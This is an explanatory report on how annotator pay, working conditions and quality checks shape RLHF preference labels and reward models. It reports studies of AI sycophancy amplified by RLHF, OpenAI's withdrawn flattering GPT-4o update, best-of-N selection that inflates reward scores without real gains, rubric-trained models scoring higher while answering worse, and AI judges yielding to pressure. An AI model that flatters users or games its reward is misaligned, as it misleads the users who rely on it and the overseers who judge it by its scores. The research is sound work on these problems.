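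Better working conditions might prevent some of the strain. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project on training models to be both helpful and harmless, annotators worked eight hours a day with weekends off and had regular in-person meetings to relieve stress. Their estimated average pay was $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average. The ethics statement describing these arrangements gives no measurement of their effect on stress or labels.

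Any effect on the labels may also fade before it reaches users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that later rounds of training, with different annotators, could dilute or override it. Using models as judges also reduces the share of labels from strained annotators. But if a model judge had learned to favour immediate sympathy, it could pass that preference on to the next model.

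## What do careless or slanted labels do to a reward model?

Annotators who rush, copy a reviewer's taste or flag answers out of caution put wrong labels into the training data. The harm depends largely on whether the mistakes favour the same kind of answer. A reward model can learn from data with many random errors, but a smaller number of mistakes that share a bias can teach it the wrong preference.

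### Careless labels weaken the signal

Suppose 80% of careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula, run backwards, turns a share of votes P into a gap between the two answers' scores:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A share of 0.8 gives a gap of 1.39. If the annotators' commitment rate is 0.6, so that they choose at random on four items in ten, A's share falls to 0.68 and the gap to 0.75. A still wins, as it would at any commitment rate above zero, but the gap is only a little over half what it should be.

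The developer can make up for this by collecting more labels. If five careful annotators vote on the pair, the majority chooses A 94% of the time. With a commitment rate of 0.6, a majority of five chooses A only 81% of the time, and the developer needs 17 annotators to reach 94%.

Experiments usually describe errors as the share of labels that are reversed. An annotator with a commitment rate of 0.6 labels 60% of comparisons carefully and guesses on the other 40%. On average, half of those guesses are wrong, so the effect is the same as reversing 20% of careful labels.

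### Slanted labels can reverse the ranking

Suppose careful annotators prefer the longer of two answers only 40% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from people who pick the longer one without reading. The longer answer then gets 58% of the labels (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1).

| Labels | Longer answer's share | Its lead in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All careful | 40% | −0.41 |
| 70% careful, 30% coin tosses | 43% | −0.28 |
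| 70% careful, 30% always the longer answer | 58% | +0.32 |

The last two rows have the same number of careless annotators, but the winner changed only in the row where they shared a habit. In this example, the ranking reverses once that habit accounts for more than one in six labels.

More data helps with coin-toss labels because they favor neither answer. The longer answer would win a majority by luck about 6% of the time with 100 labels and practically never with 1,000. When annotators share a habit of favoring the longer answer, it wins about 94% of the time with 100 labels and almost always with 1,000, so the extra labels make the wrong result more certain.

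Developers collect few labels for each pair of answers, so a reward model learns from features that many pairs share, such as length or tone. Labels chosen at random are unrelated to these features and largely cancel out across pairs, but a habit of choosing longer answers creates a pattern that the model can learn.

Majority voting has the same limits as more data. It helps when annotators make mistakes independently and most would otherwise be right. In the slanted example, a panel of five picks the longer answer 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 picks it 95% of the time. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, disagreement is mostly random error when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, they hold stable views, and the task records those views without distortion. Annotators told to choose the more "helpful" answer may not meet the first condition.

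Voting also costs more per pair. For the price of five labels on one pair, the developer could buy one label on each of five pairs, and training would average out some of the errors even without a vote.

### What happened when researchers reversed labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated annotators whose error rate they could control. They trained a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, and the simulated annotators labelled them, getting between 5% and 50% wrong. The researchers trained the small model on these labels and counted how often the gold model scored the small model's new answers higher than its old ones.

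When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model somewhat at 45%, the error rate expected from annotators who judge one pair in ten with care and guess on the rest. At 50%, when the labels contained no information, training made the model worse.

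Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of labels in real preference data are wrong, based on how often labels disagree with a reference such as experts' choices. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate. But if the figures are roughly right, some datasets are close to the point where each further mistake does much more harm.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the commitment model, because it replaced labels with arbitrary ones instead of reversing them. In that test, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when 25% of its labels were arbitrary, 0.757 when 50% were, and 0.532, close to guessing, when all of them were. Its scores on safety questions held up well except when all the labels were arbitrary, perhaps because the right answer to many of those questions is obvious.

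Wrong labels can shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers while barely changing its accuracy, which counts only which answer scores higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained reward models of two sizes. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, and reversing 33% did so in the larger. The formula above gives 22% for a pair that divides careful people 80 to 20. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

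Wu's results also show that random labeling errors can produce a systematic bias. As the labels got worse, the correlation between the smaller reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed. This apparently happens because a reward model with little else to learn from relies on superficial features.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preferred answer 40% of the time, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that mistakes concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as other mistakes. The results probably differ because Gao's simulated annotators chose almost at random on the closest pairs, whereas Wu reversed every one. If so, a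 tired annotator who guesses on close pairs does limited harm, but one who always follows a reviewer's taste on them could do much more.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random and slanted errors by training a small language model on Anthropic's data with some labels reversed, either at random or to favour shorter answers. With direct preference optimization, the model identified the better answer 62.9% of the time when 20% of labels were reversed at random, but only 54.3% of the time, not far above guessing, when 20% were reversed to favour shorter answers.

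### Training that allows for mistakes

If a developer knows that a share ε of its labels is reversed at random, it can undo the effect on average:

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the first example, ε is 0.2, and the formula turns the observed 0.68 back into 0.8. Some noise-tolerant training methods build this kind of correction into how the model learns from each pair.

But the correction works only if the errors are random. In the length example, a developer who thought 30% of the labels were coin tosses would set ε at 0.15. The formula would then turn the observed 58% into 61%, further from the 40% that careful people would give.

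Something similar may have happened in Cho and colleagues' experiment, which also tested Dr.DPO, a method designed to cope with wrong labels. Dr.DPO beat ordinary training when the reversals were random (64.2% against 62.9%) but did worse when they depended on length (49.2% against 54.3%). Careful labels may look like the exceptions when enough labels follow the same mistaken rule.

Other methods try to identify which pairs people mislabel. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes one that uses features such as length to estimate the chance that a label is reversed. When reversals depended on the pair, it performed better than methods that assumed a uniform error rate. But a method like this has to include the right feature, so a correction for length will miss the slant if annotators have been copying a reviewer's fondness for headings.

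Cho and colleagues' own method makes a small change to the model that weakens its preferences in general, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preference weakens most. It doesn't try to estimate errors. When 20% of labels were reversed at random, 30% of labels were wrong in the fifth of the data with the lowest weights, compared with 17% in the fifth with the highest. The method is useful, but most of the labels it discounted heavily were still correct.

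The method also doesn't recover the performance lost to label errors. On a larger model with clean labels, it won 35.7% of comparisons on a standard test, against 32.1% for SimPO, a common alternative. With 20% of labels reversed at random, it won 27.8% and SimPO won 25.1%. The method stayed ahead but lost about eight percentage points, compared with seven for SimPO.

A method can also flip labels that look wrong. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) could correct between 27% and 85% of the reversed labels, and it did best when the mistake was clear-cut. Most tests of these methods use labels reversed on purpose, such as the 20% and 40% in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026). These tests show how well a method handles the kinds of error chosen for the test, but real annotators' errors may follow patterns that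 nobody has thought to simulate.

### Removing suspicious labels

A developer can clean the data before training instead of changing the training method. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained the same language model on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

The best method compared each label with the judgments of six public reward models and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with the label. This raised the average score on all four datasets, but the gain was larger on Anthropic's data (from 6.0 to 7.3) than on UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI-generated ratings (from 4.1 to 4.3). Reversing labels that GPT-4o disagreed with lowered the average on all four. When the judge is wrong, reversing a label does more harm than removing the pair, because it replaces a good label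 with a bad one.

Some of these gains could come from biases that the reward models share, because reward models chose which labels to remove and another reward model measured the improvement. If they all score long answers higher, the committee will reject careful labels that favour short ones. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers at least as good as the originals in 65% to 77% of comparisons, but it may have the same biases.

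Gao and colleagues tested a different filter, which kept only pairs with a clear difference between the answers. It helped when labeling errors clustered on close pairs, even though the best setting removed more than half the data. It didn't help against random label reversals, which were just as common among clear pairs. The filter also relied on the gold model's scores, which no real developer has.

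### Optimisation magnifies the slant

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when RLHF trains a language model on a slanted reward. In the simplest case, where every longer answer has the same lead in score over every shorter one,

odds of a longer answer after training = odds before × e^(β × lead)

β (beta) stands for how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model starts out writing longer and shorter answers equally often. With the slanted labels from the table and β at 1, it will write longer answers 58% of the time, matching the labels. With β at 5 it will write them 83% of the time, and with β at 10, 96%.

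With careful labels and β at 5, the model would write the longer kind only 12% of the time. If 30% of labels were chosen by coin toss, that would rise to 20%. Stronger optimisation thus partly makes up for random error, because it also magnifies the correct preference, but when labels are slanted, it pushes the model much further in the wrong direction.

Developers can also optimise without further training by using best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the developer uses the one the reward model scores highest. Wu tried this on 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and checked the results with a reward model trained on the original labels. When the reward model choosing the answers had been trained on data with half the labels reversed, its choices were no better than random. Its own scores for them still rose as N increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores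 would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions, with a wrong answer in place of X. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all.

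On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model either more or less truthful, depending on what the reward model has learned.

The researchers also suggest that annotators might favour agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts. An annotator whose prompt contains a mistake may believe it and prefer the reply that repeats it. The researchers expect less sycophancy when someone else does the judging, but they haven't tested this. Their suggestion is relevant to platforms such as Outlier, where annotators often judge answers to prompts they wrote.

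### What has appeared in released models

The public reward models in this study came from real preference training, and the researchers didn't introduce the slant themselves. They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before that training. These findings are better evidence about existing systems than the experiments with reversed labels. However, the researchers chose test questions to invite sycophancy, so the results reveal little about how often it occurs in ordinary use.

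In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the model's behaviour got worse because training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. The case shows that slanted feedback can affect a publicly released model through a reward signal, but it doesn't implicate paid annotators.

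No known study has linked a fault in a deployed model to its annotators' pay, unpaid hours or fear of removal. The link is an inference from separate evidence on annotators' behavior and on the effects of bad labels in experiments.

### Why a bad model rarely leads back to an annotator

Suppose one annotator supplied 500 of a dataset's 100,000 labels and always picked the longer answer. In the length example, she would raise the longer answer's share from 40% to 40.3%, which nobody would notice. Sixty annotators like her would raise it to 58%, reversing the ranking. Removing any one of them would leave the ranking reversed, so no single annotator's labels would appear to be the cause.

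Liu and colleagues point out that the finished model's quality is also a delayed and noisy measure of one annotator's effort, because developers train the model on pooled human and AI-made data and judge it on dozens of tests.

Researchers can use influence functions to trace some faults to individual labels. These functions estimate how a model's errors on a test set would change if one training example counted slightly more. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues planted slanted labels among 15,000 comparisons, making 6.6% of the labels favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.2% favour sycophantic ones in another. Influence functions found these labels more reliably than GPT-4o or standard methods for spotting unusual data.

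To find the bias towards length, the researchers built a test set of 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. But a developer who doesn't suspect a particular slant wouldn't know which test set to build.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's original labels. Reviewers checked 100 of the labels it flagged and considered 47 wrong. That rate is useful for cleaning data, but if a platform removed the annotator behind each flagged label, about half of the removals would be for labels that reviewers did not consider wrong.

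Even when a label is certainly wrong, a developer can trace it to an annotator only if the data record who made it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include annotators' identities and usually leave out their workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Without records of those working conditions, a developer who identified the annotator might still not learn that she made the label in her tenth hour of work.

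### Does AI feedback remove the problem?

An AI judge doesn't get tired or worry about its next project. Its mistakes may be easier to correct, since a developer can change its instructions and relabel everything. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to use feedback based on explicit rules or supervision by models, so that training doesn't inherit annotators' biases.

AI judges haven't been much more accurate than people, however. Gao and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which AI judges gave the wrong answer on 15% to 34% of comparisons and human judges on 19% to 37%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their mistakes may be more harmful than people's because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while two annotators may make different ones.

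*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates slanted labels with an AI judge whose scoring rule combines the true preference with an adjustable bias. The stronger the bias, the more of its labels are wrong. The judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, so asking it again doesn't correct its errors. These results follow from the simulation's design, but real annotators could show the same pattern.

An AI judge may have learned the bias from people. Suppose a developer trains a judge on the labels that favour the longer answer 58% of the time, and has it pick whichever answer scores higher. The judge will then pick the longer answer every time, so the next model's labels will all favour longer answers, even though the annotators favoured them only modestly.

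Language models acting as judges can also give in to pressure. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers and then challenged their choices. The thirteen models with usable results abandoned their original choice at a median rate of 91%. When he calmly told models that they had picked the other answer, nine nearly always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. A labelling system wouldn't normally challenge its judge's choices, but instructions that hint at the expected answer might have a similar effect.

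Mistakes in AI feedback can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset that many researchers have used to train models. Correcting the ratings changed which answer won in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by looking through the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### What a careless rubric does

Developers commonly use the sum of the points in a task's rubric as the reward, so one bad criterion affects the score of every answer to that task (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*).

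The lawyer's rubric gives two points for citing the controlling statute. If she is in a hurry and writes only "cites a statute", an answer that cites an irrelevant statute will earn the same two points. A preference label affects one comparison, but this criterion will help grade 160 answers if the model attempts the task 16 times in each of ten rounds of training. The damage may stay within one task if the rubric is specific to it, but it will spread if the lawyer makes the same mistake in every rubric she writes.

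*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on those words might reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, even if the rest of the conversation shows that the user is well past that stage. Training on that rubric teaches the model to respond to the literal request and ignore the context. To avoid this, the project's rubric writers read several answers and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. This takes time, so freelancers have a reason to skip it if their platform doesn't pay for it.

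An AI judge can misapply even a well-written criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", where a judge gives an answer a high score on a criterion although the answer doesn't contain the required information. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a rubric's wording and layout can also change the scores. Better-paid rubric writers might prevent some of these problems by testing their criteria on sample answers, but they don't control how the judge applies them.

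Adding up rubric points can itself lower the quality of a model's answers. In experiments described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised models' rubric scores, but a judge without the rubric preferred answers from a model without that training. The researchers then kept the criteria the same and changed only how the judge combined them. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered a third of the lost quality. Having the judge consider the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%.

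## Which payments and checks produce better labels?

Training methods that tolerate mistakes undo only part of the harm from bad labels, so platforms have good reason to prevent the mistakes. They can check annotators' work and tie pay to the result, or they can improve working conditions. The checks are supported by well-developed theory and a little experimental evidence. The case for better conditions relies much more on inference.

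### Expert review

Platforms commonly check an annotator's labels by having an expert, such as a manager or senior annotator, label some of the same pairs and counting how often the two agree. According to Coyne, OpenAI gave a "soft" rejection to applicants to be InstructGPT annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how much agreement reveals about an annotator's commitment rate, η:

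chance of agreeing with the expert = (1 + cη)/2

Here c measures how clearly the annotator and the expert share a preference, averaged over all pairs of answers. If each of them, judging with care, would choose answer A 90% of the time, the value for that pair is 0.64. If each would choose it 60% of the time, the value is only 0.04. If they lean in opposite directions, the value is negative.

When c averages 0.2, an annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is always careful agrees 60% of the time. The expert would have to relabel about 6,500 pairs from each annotator to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

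A better test could use fewer items, because disagreement on a pair with a clear winner is more informative than disagreement on a close pair. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of items any test would need, even one given the share of people who prefer each answer. On three of four datasets, the minimum was roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator. On the fourth, Skywork, it was far lower because most of the pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, reviewing 100 to 500 of them every week would take so much expert time that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, though their work would also need checking.

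Expert review also fails to separate care from taste. If passing requires 75% agreement, an annotator who is always careful but has a c of 0.4 agrees 70% of the time and fails, while one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs but has a c of 0.7 agrees 78% of the time and passes. A developer that wants annotators to apply its own views may accept this, but one that wants to know what the public thinks would wrongly reject the careful annotator.

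### Asking the same person twice

A self-consistency check doesn't need an expert, only some repeated pairs. In Liu and colleagues' model,

chance of the same choice twice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ (delta) is the share of carefully judged pairs on which an annotator's second choice is no better than a coin toss. With δ at 0.1, someone who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats her choice 86% of the time, and someone who is always careful repeats it 95% of the time. About 110 repeated pairs would be enough to tell these two apart, so the platform would only have to buy about 110 extra labels from each.

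In the simpler formula given earlier, δ equals 1 − η because an annotator's only lapses come from taking no more care the second time than the first.

Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small, but they didn't measure it. If a careful annotator changes her mind on one pair in ten because the answers are close, she repeats her choice 90% of the time, as does someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and never changes her mind on the rest. As Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people may often change their minds on questions where they have no firm opinion. Repeated pairs could help developers find such questions, since a pair on which many annotators reverse their choice probably has no settled answer.

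The check cannot detect a consistent bad habit. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer makes the same choice every time, and with δ at 0.1 the formula would give her an impossible commitment rate of 111%. If the platform swaps the positions of the two answers on the second showing, it will catch anyone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always chooses the longer answer.

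### Golden questions

Golden questions avoid differences of taste because their answers are hardly in dispute. Liu and colleagues argue that these questions should also look like ordinary tasks, so that annotators treat them the same way. The researchers use a reward model to estimate the chance that one answer beats the other, and select the pairs with the most certain estimates. Human experts can then remove unsuitable pairs. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

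In an experiment, 90 annotators from Prolific each chose the safer of two answers on nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the other seven pairs. The remaining 45 saw the same golden questions with a sentence telling them which answer to choose.

Among annotators given disguised golden questions, those who answered both correctly chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who made a mistake. Among those who saw the added sentence, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated good annotators from bad ones slightly better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. That 4-point difference is less than a third of a question per person over seven questions, and could easily be chance in groups this small.

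The added sentences may also have confused careful people. One told them to choose an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although their task was to choose the safer answer, so anyone who followed the main instructions would have failed that check.

The experiment didn't test whether the bonus improved anyone's work, because both groups could earn it. It also used only pairs with fairly clear answers, so it doesn't show whether people who pass golden questions take care on close pairs.

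Two golden questions are too few to judge one person. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of all pairs gets 90% of the clear ones right, so she passes both questions 81% of the time. If the platform required a perfect score on 30 questions, she would pass only 4% of the time, but a careful annotator who gets 2% of questions wrong would fail 45% of the time. The platform therefore has to allow some mistakes. Liu and colleagues recommend from a few tens to a hundred questions.

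Workers can also find the golden questions by comparing the questions they were given. In 2018, Checco, Bates and Demartini described how a group of crowd workers could do this because the supply of golden questions is limited. If each ordinary pair goes to one person while everyone sees the same 50 golden ones, any pair that two workers both remember is almost certainly a test. They can then answer those carefully and rush the rest. A larger supply makes this harder, but someone has to find and check the extra questions.

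If a reward model used to choose golden questions has learned to favour long answers, some of the questions may reward annotators for favouring them too. Choosing questions this way also leaves out close pairs by design, so an annotator who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the hard ones will pass.

### When annotators can copy an AI

A chatbot will probably answer most of these golden questions correctly, since another model had already predicted the answers with high confidence. An annotator who lets a chatbot do her work could pass without reading anything.

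Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider people who see an AI's suggested answer and decide how carefully to check it. Suppose an annotator needs at least $1 to make the effort of checking a label worthwhile, and she always finds the mistake if there is one. A bonus for each correct label then has to be at least $5 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and at least $50 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy has to rise in this way as the AI improves, including payments based on golden questions or on agreement with other people. More elaborate payment rules may slow the rise but can't stop it.

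One proposed solution is to show annotators a deliberately wrong suggestion on a random share of items and pay them a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of the items are traps, a bonus of just over $20 makes checking worthwhile for annotators, however good the AI is. For an annotator who catches every trap, the bonuses average a little over $1 per item.

This works only if the platform knows the right answer and controls the suggestion. If an annotator secretly asks a chatbot on her phone, the platform has to find items that chatbots get wrong, and these may not resemble the ordinary work. The traps also need to look like natural mistakes, so Yin and colleagues suggest using past AI errors that people have already corrected.

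Other methods don't need a correct answer for each item. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the weaker model's answers as a sign of poor labelling. The method was designed for ordinary users, who have no contract and take no tests, but a platform could try it on freelancers. It would need many pairs per person, because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

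*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payments that depend on how a person's answers relate to other people's. In one, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted, so someone with an unusual opinion has less reason to hide it. But the prediction takes extra time, and annotators would have to understand and trust a rather strange payment rule.

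The three basic checks catch different people.

| Annotator | Expert review | Self-consistency check | Golden questions chosen by a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses at random | Fails, but only after many items | Fails | Fails |
| Always picks the longer answer | Depends on the expert's taste | Passes | Depends on how often the longer answer is better |
| Copies a chatbot | Often passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |
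| Copies the expert's taste | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | May fail | Passes | Usually passes |

A platform that combined the checks would catch more careless people, but someone who copied the expert's taste could still pass all three.

### Bonuses

Once a platform has a measure of quality, it can pay an all-or-nothing bonus to everyone above a threshold, or a bonus proportional to measured quality. Both make pay depend partly on luck. Annotators who dislike uncertain pay will want more money to accept it, and people who depend on the income probably dislike it most.

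How much luck affects an annotator's pay depends on the check. Suppose a platform wants to pay her $1 more for judging 100% of pairs carefully instead of 90%. With the values of c and δ used above, the extra care raises her agreement with an expert by one percentage point and her agreement with herself by 4.5 points. The platform must therefore pay $1 per point under expert review but only 22 cents per point under a self-consistency check. If it checks 100 items, chance alone will typically move her pay by about $5 under expert review and 65 cents under self-consistency.

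In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare proportional and all-or-nothing bonuses with an ideal contract in which the company can see quality directly. The shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n for proportional bonuses and 1/√(n log n) for all-or-nothing ones, where n is the number of items checked. Checking 400 items instead of 100 would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size with a proportional bonus, but only to about 44% with an all-or-nothing one. These results come from theory and simulations, not from paying real annotators.

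An all-or-nothing bonus also gives annotators a reason to aim just above the threshold. Suppose the platform pays the bonus to everyone who gets at least 85% of clear golden questions right. With 20 questions, an annotator who takes care on 84% of pairs has a 93% chance of earning it. With 200 questions, luck matters less, and she has about the same chance if she takes care on only 76%. Adding questions would therefore lead annotators to take less care unless the platform also raised the threshold.

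Proportional bonuses reward improvement at every level, but Liu and colleagues point out in their work on golden questions that these bonuses give the company less control over how much care annotators take. A threshold bonus sets a clear standard. Whichever bonus a platform uses, it should first make sure that its measure reflects label quality, since a proportional bonus for self-consistency would pay the most to someone who always picked the longer answer.

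Real workers don't always aim for the threshold. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports an experiment on ordinary crowd work in which workers who knew that a 70% rating was enough still averaged 94%. When the bar was 96% and workers could see it, 200 of 267 stopped once their rating fell below it. The higher bar seems to have affected who kept working more than how well they worked. The researchers suggest people were protecting their acceptance rate, the share of their past work that customers had approved. If a good record won't bring an annotator more work, she may have less reason to exceed the minimum.

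*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, warns that large bonuses may not produce better work and recommends testing them in a pilot first. It distinguishes bonuses for performance from bonuses for completing the work and bonuses given at random. The bonus Outlier workers described, for finishing 200 tasks in a day, was a completion bonus.

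### What better conditions would cost

The cost of paying applicants to take tests depends on how many take them, and the cost per hour of work also depends on the project's length. If a five-hour test pays $15 an hour and one applicant in five passes, each recruit costs the platform $375. That adds $12.50 an hour to the cost of a 30-hour project but $1.25 an hour to a 300-hour one. At the 1% to 2% acceptance rate Mercor claims, testing every applicant this way would cost $3,750 to $7,500 per recruit.

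A platform that had to pay applicants to take its tests would shorten the tests or shortlist people first. Rejected applicants would waste less time, but fewer people with unusual backgrounds would get to show what they can do. Some people would also apply just for the fee, perhaps under several names, so the platform would need to check identities before the test.

Paid training could affect labels more directly, because annotators would no longer lose money by reading the guidelines. It would also give platforms a reason to recruit fewer people. Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of tasks a week, and an update to the guidelines takes an hour to read. If 150 people share the tasks, each gets less than seven hours of work, and the platform pays for 150 hours of reading. With 50 people, each gets 20 hours, and the platform pays for 50 hours of reading.

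Limiting recruitment also has drawbacks. Customers may wait longer for rush jobs, and people outside the team can't join, though those already on a smaller team spend less time waiting for work.

Guaranteed hours move the risk of cancelled work from the annotator to the platform. If a platform guarantees annotators ten hours a week at $25 an hour but has no work for them every fifth week, it pays each one $1,250 over five weeks for 40 hours of work, or $31.25 an hour. It could charge customers more or offer a lower hourly rate, which some annotators might accept in return for a steady income. Others, such as the social worker who trains models in the evenings, might prefer to keep their hours flexible.

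Guaranteed hours make a place on a project more valuable, which encourages annotators to be careful but also to conform. Guaranteed hours should therefore work better alongside checks that don't depend on one person's opinion.

Appeals look like the cheapest of these changes. Suppose a platform has 100 annotators, ten of them careless, and uses checks that result in the removal of nine careless annotators and 5% of the careful ones. About a third of the people removed would have done nothing wrong. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each case before the removal took effect, the reviews would take about seven hours in all. With fewer mistaken removals, the threat of removal would also give annotators a stronger reason to take care.

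New EU rules require platforms to give written reasons when they suspend an account. This is harder when the evidence is an annotator's answers to golden questions, which are hidden tests. If the platform tells her which ones she got wrong, she can warn other annotators. It could instead tell her what kind of mistake she made and let an independent reviewer see the questions. European platforms will have to find a compromise like this.

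### What vendors and developers report

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these practices. The researchers work for Nvidia, which makes chips and develops language models. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled their dataset. Scale AI managed the work on general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated, a translation company, managed the work in languages other than English.

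According to the paper, active annotators at Translated earn at least their local minimum wage and are paid promptly for all the work they complete. The company restricts new sign-ups and matches people with jobs, which reduces the unpaid time they spend looking for work. Annotators can talk to a human representative and appeal against bad reviews, low ratings and disciplinary action. Their contracts are clear and don't require them to give up their right to go to court.

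The paper also reports that Scale lists pay rates openly on its platform and uses standards that include the Anker methodology, a way of estimating a living wage. Scale offers round-the-clock support, staff who review pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous complaints. Neither company's listed practices include paid training or guaranteed hours.

These are the companies' own accounts, passed on by a customer, and the paper reports no independent check of them. Even if they are accurate, they may leave out a good deal. A company can list its rate openly and run a complaints hotline but still not pay for training. John described unpaid training at Outlier, which he joined a few months after work on this dataset began.

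The public can't count on getting even this much detail. Chalkidis argues that developers' silence about how they collect human feedback raises serious questions about hidden labour.

### Did any of these changes improve labels?

The Nvidia dataset seems to allow a comparison, since its two vendors describe different protections for their workers. Wang and colleagues measured agreement using weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement. It was 0.857 for Translated's annotators and between 0.894 and 0.897 for Scale's. Translated's annotators also chose "slightly better" more often, while Scale's gave stronger verdicts.

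The vendors worked in different languages and on different tasks, and the multilingual questions came from an older collection that may have been easier. The comparison therefore does not show that stronger protections made labels slightly worse, or that secure annotators felt freer to admit that two answers were close. Wang and colleagues suggest that easier questions produced smaller differences between the answers, or that Scale trained its annotators to give firmer judgements. Milder verdicts can lower this kind of kappa, because there is less variation for people to agree on.

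The agreement figures also describe the labels that remained after filtering. The researchers collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed too much. They credit the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering, and don't claim that either vendor's labour practices improved the labels.

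*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) comes closer to testing a change that would help workers. Customers on Amazon Mechanical Turk often accept only people with a minimum number of approved tasks, so newcomers may have to do a lot of badly paid work to qualify. The researchers asked American workers with different amounts of experience to judge the sentiment of a text and to work out which words referred to the same thing.

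They concluded that customers could set the minimum at 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality. Past approval rates mattered more, and people with a rate below 99% did substantially worse work. Many people also opened the harder task but abandoned it (657, compared with 216 who finished), especially in the groups that did best. Experienced workers may therefore seem to have gained more skill than they have, because they turn down tasks they can't do well.

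The study compared existing groups of workers instead of assigning people to different requirements, and its tasks had correct answers, so its figures don't apply to preference labels. But it suggests that some of the qualifying work customers demand adds little to quality. An annotation platform could find out whether the same is true of its unpaid tests by admitting some randomly chosen applicants after one hour of testing instead of five and checking whether their labels are worse.
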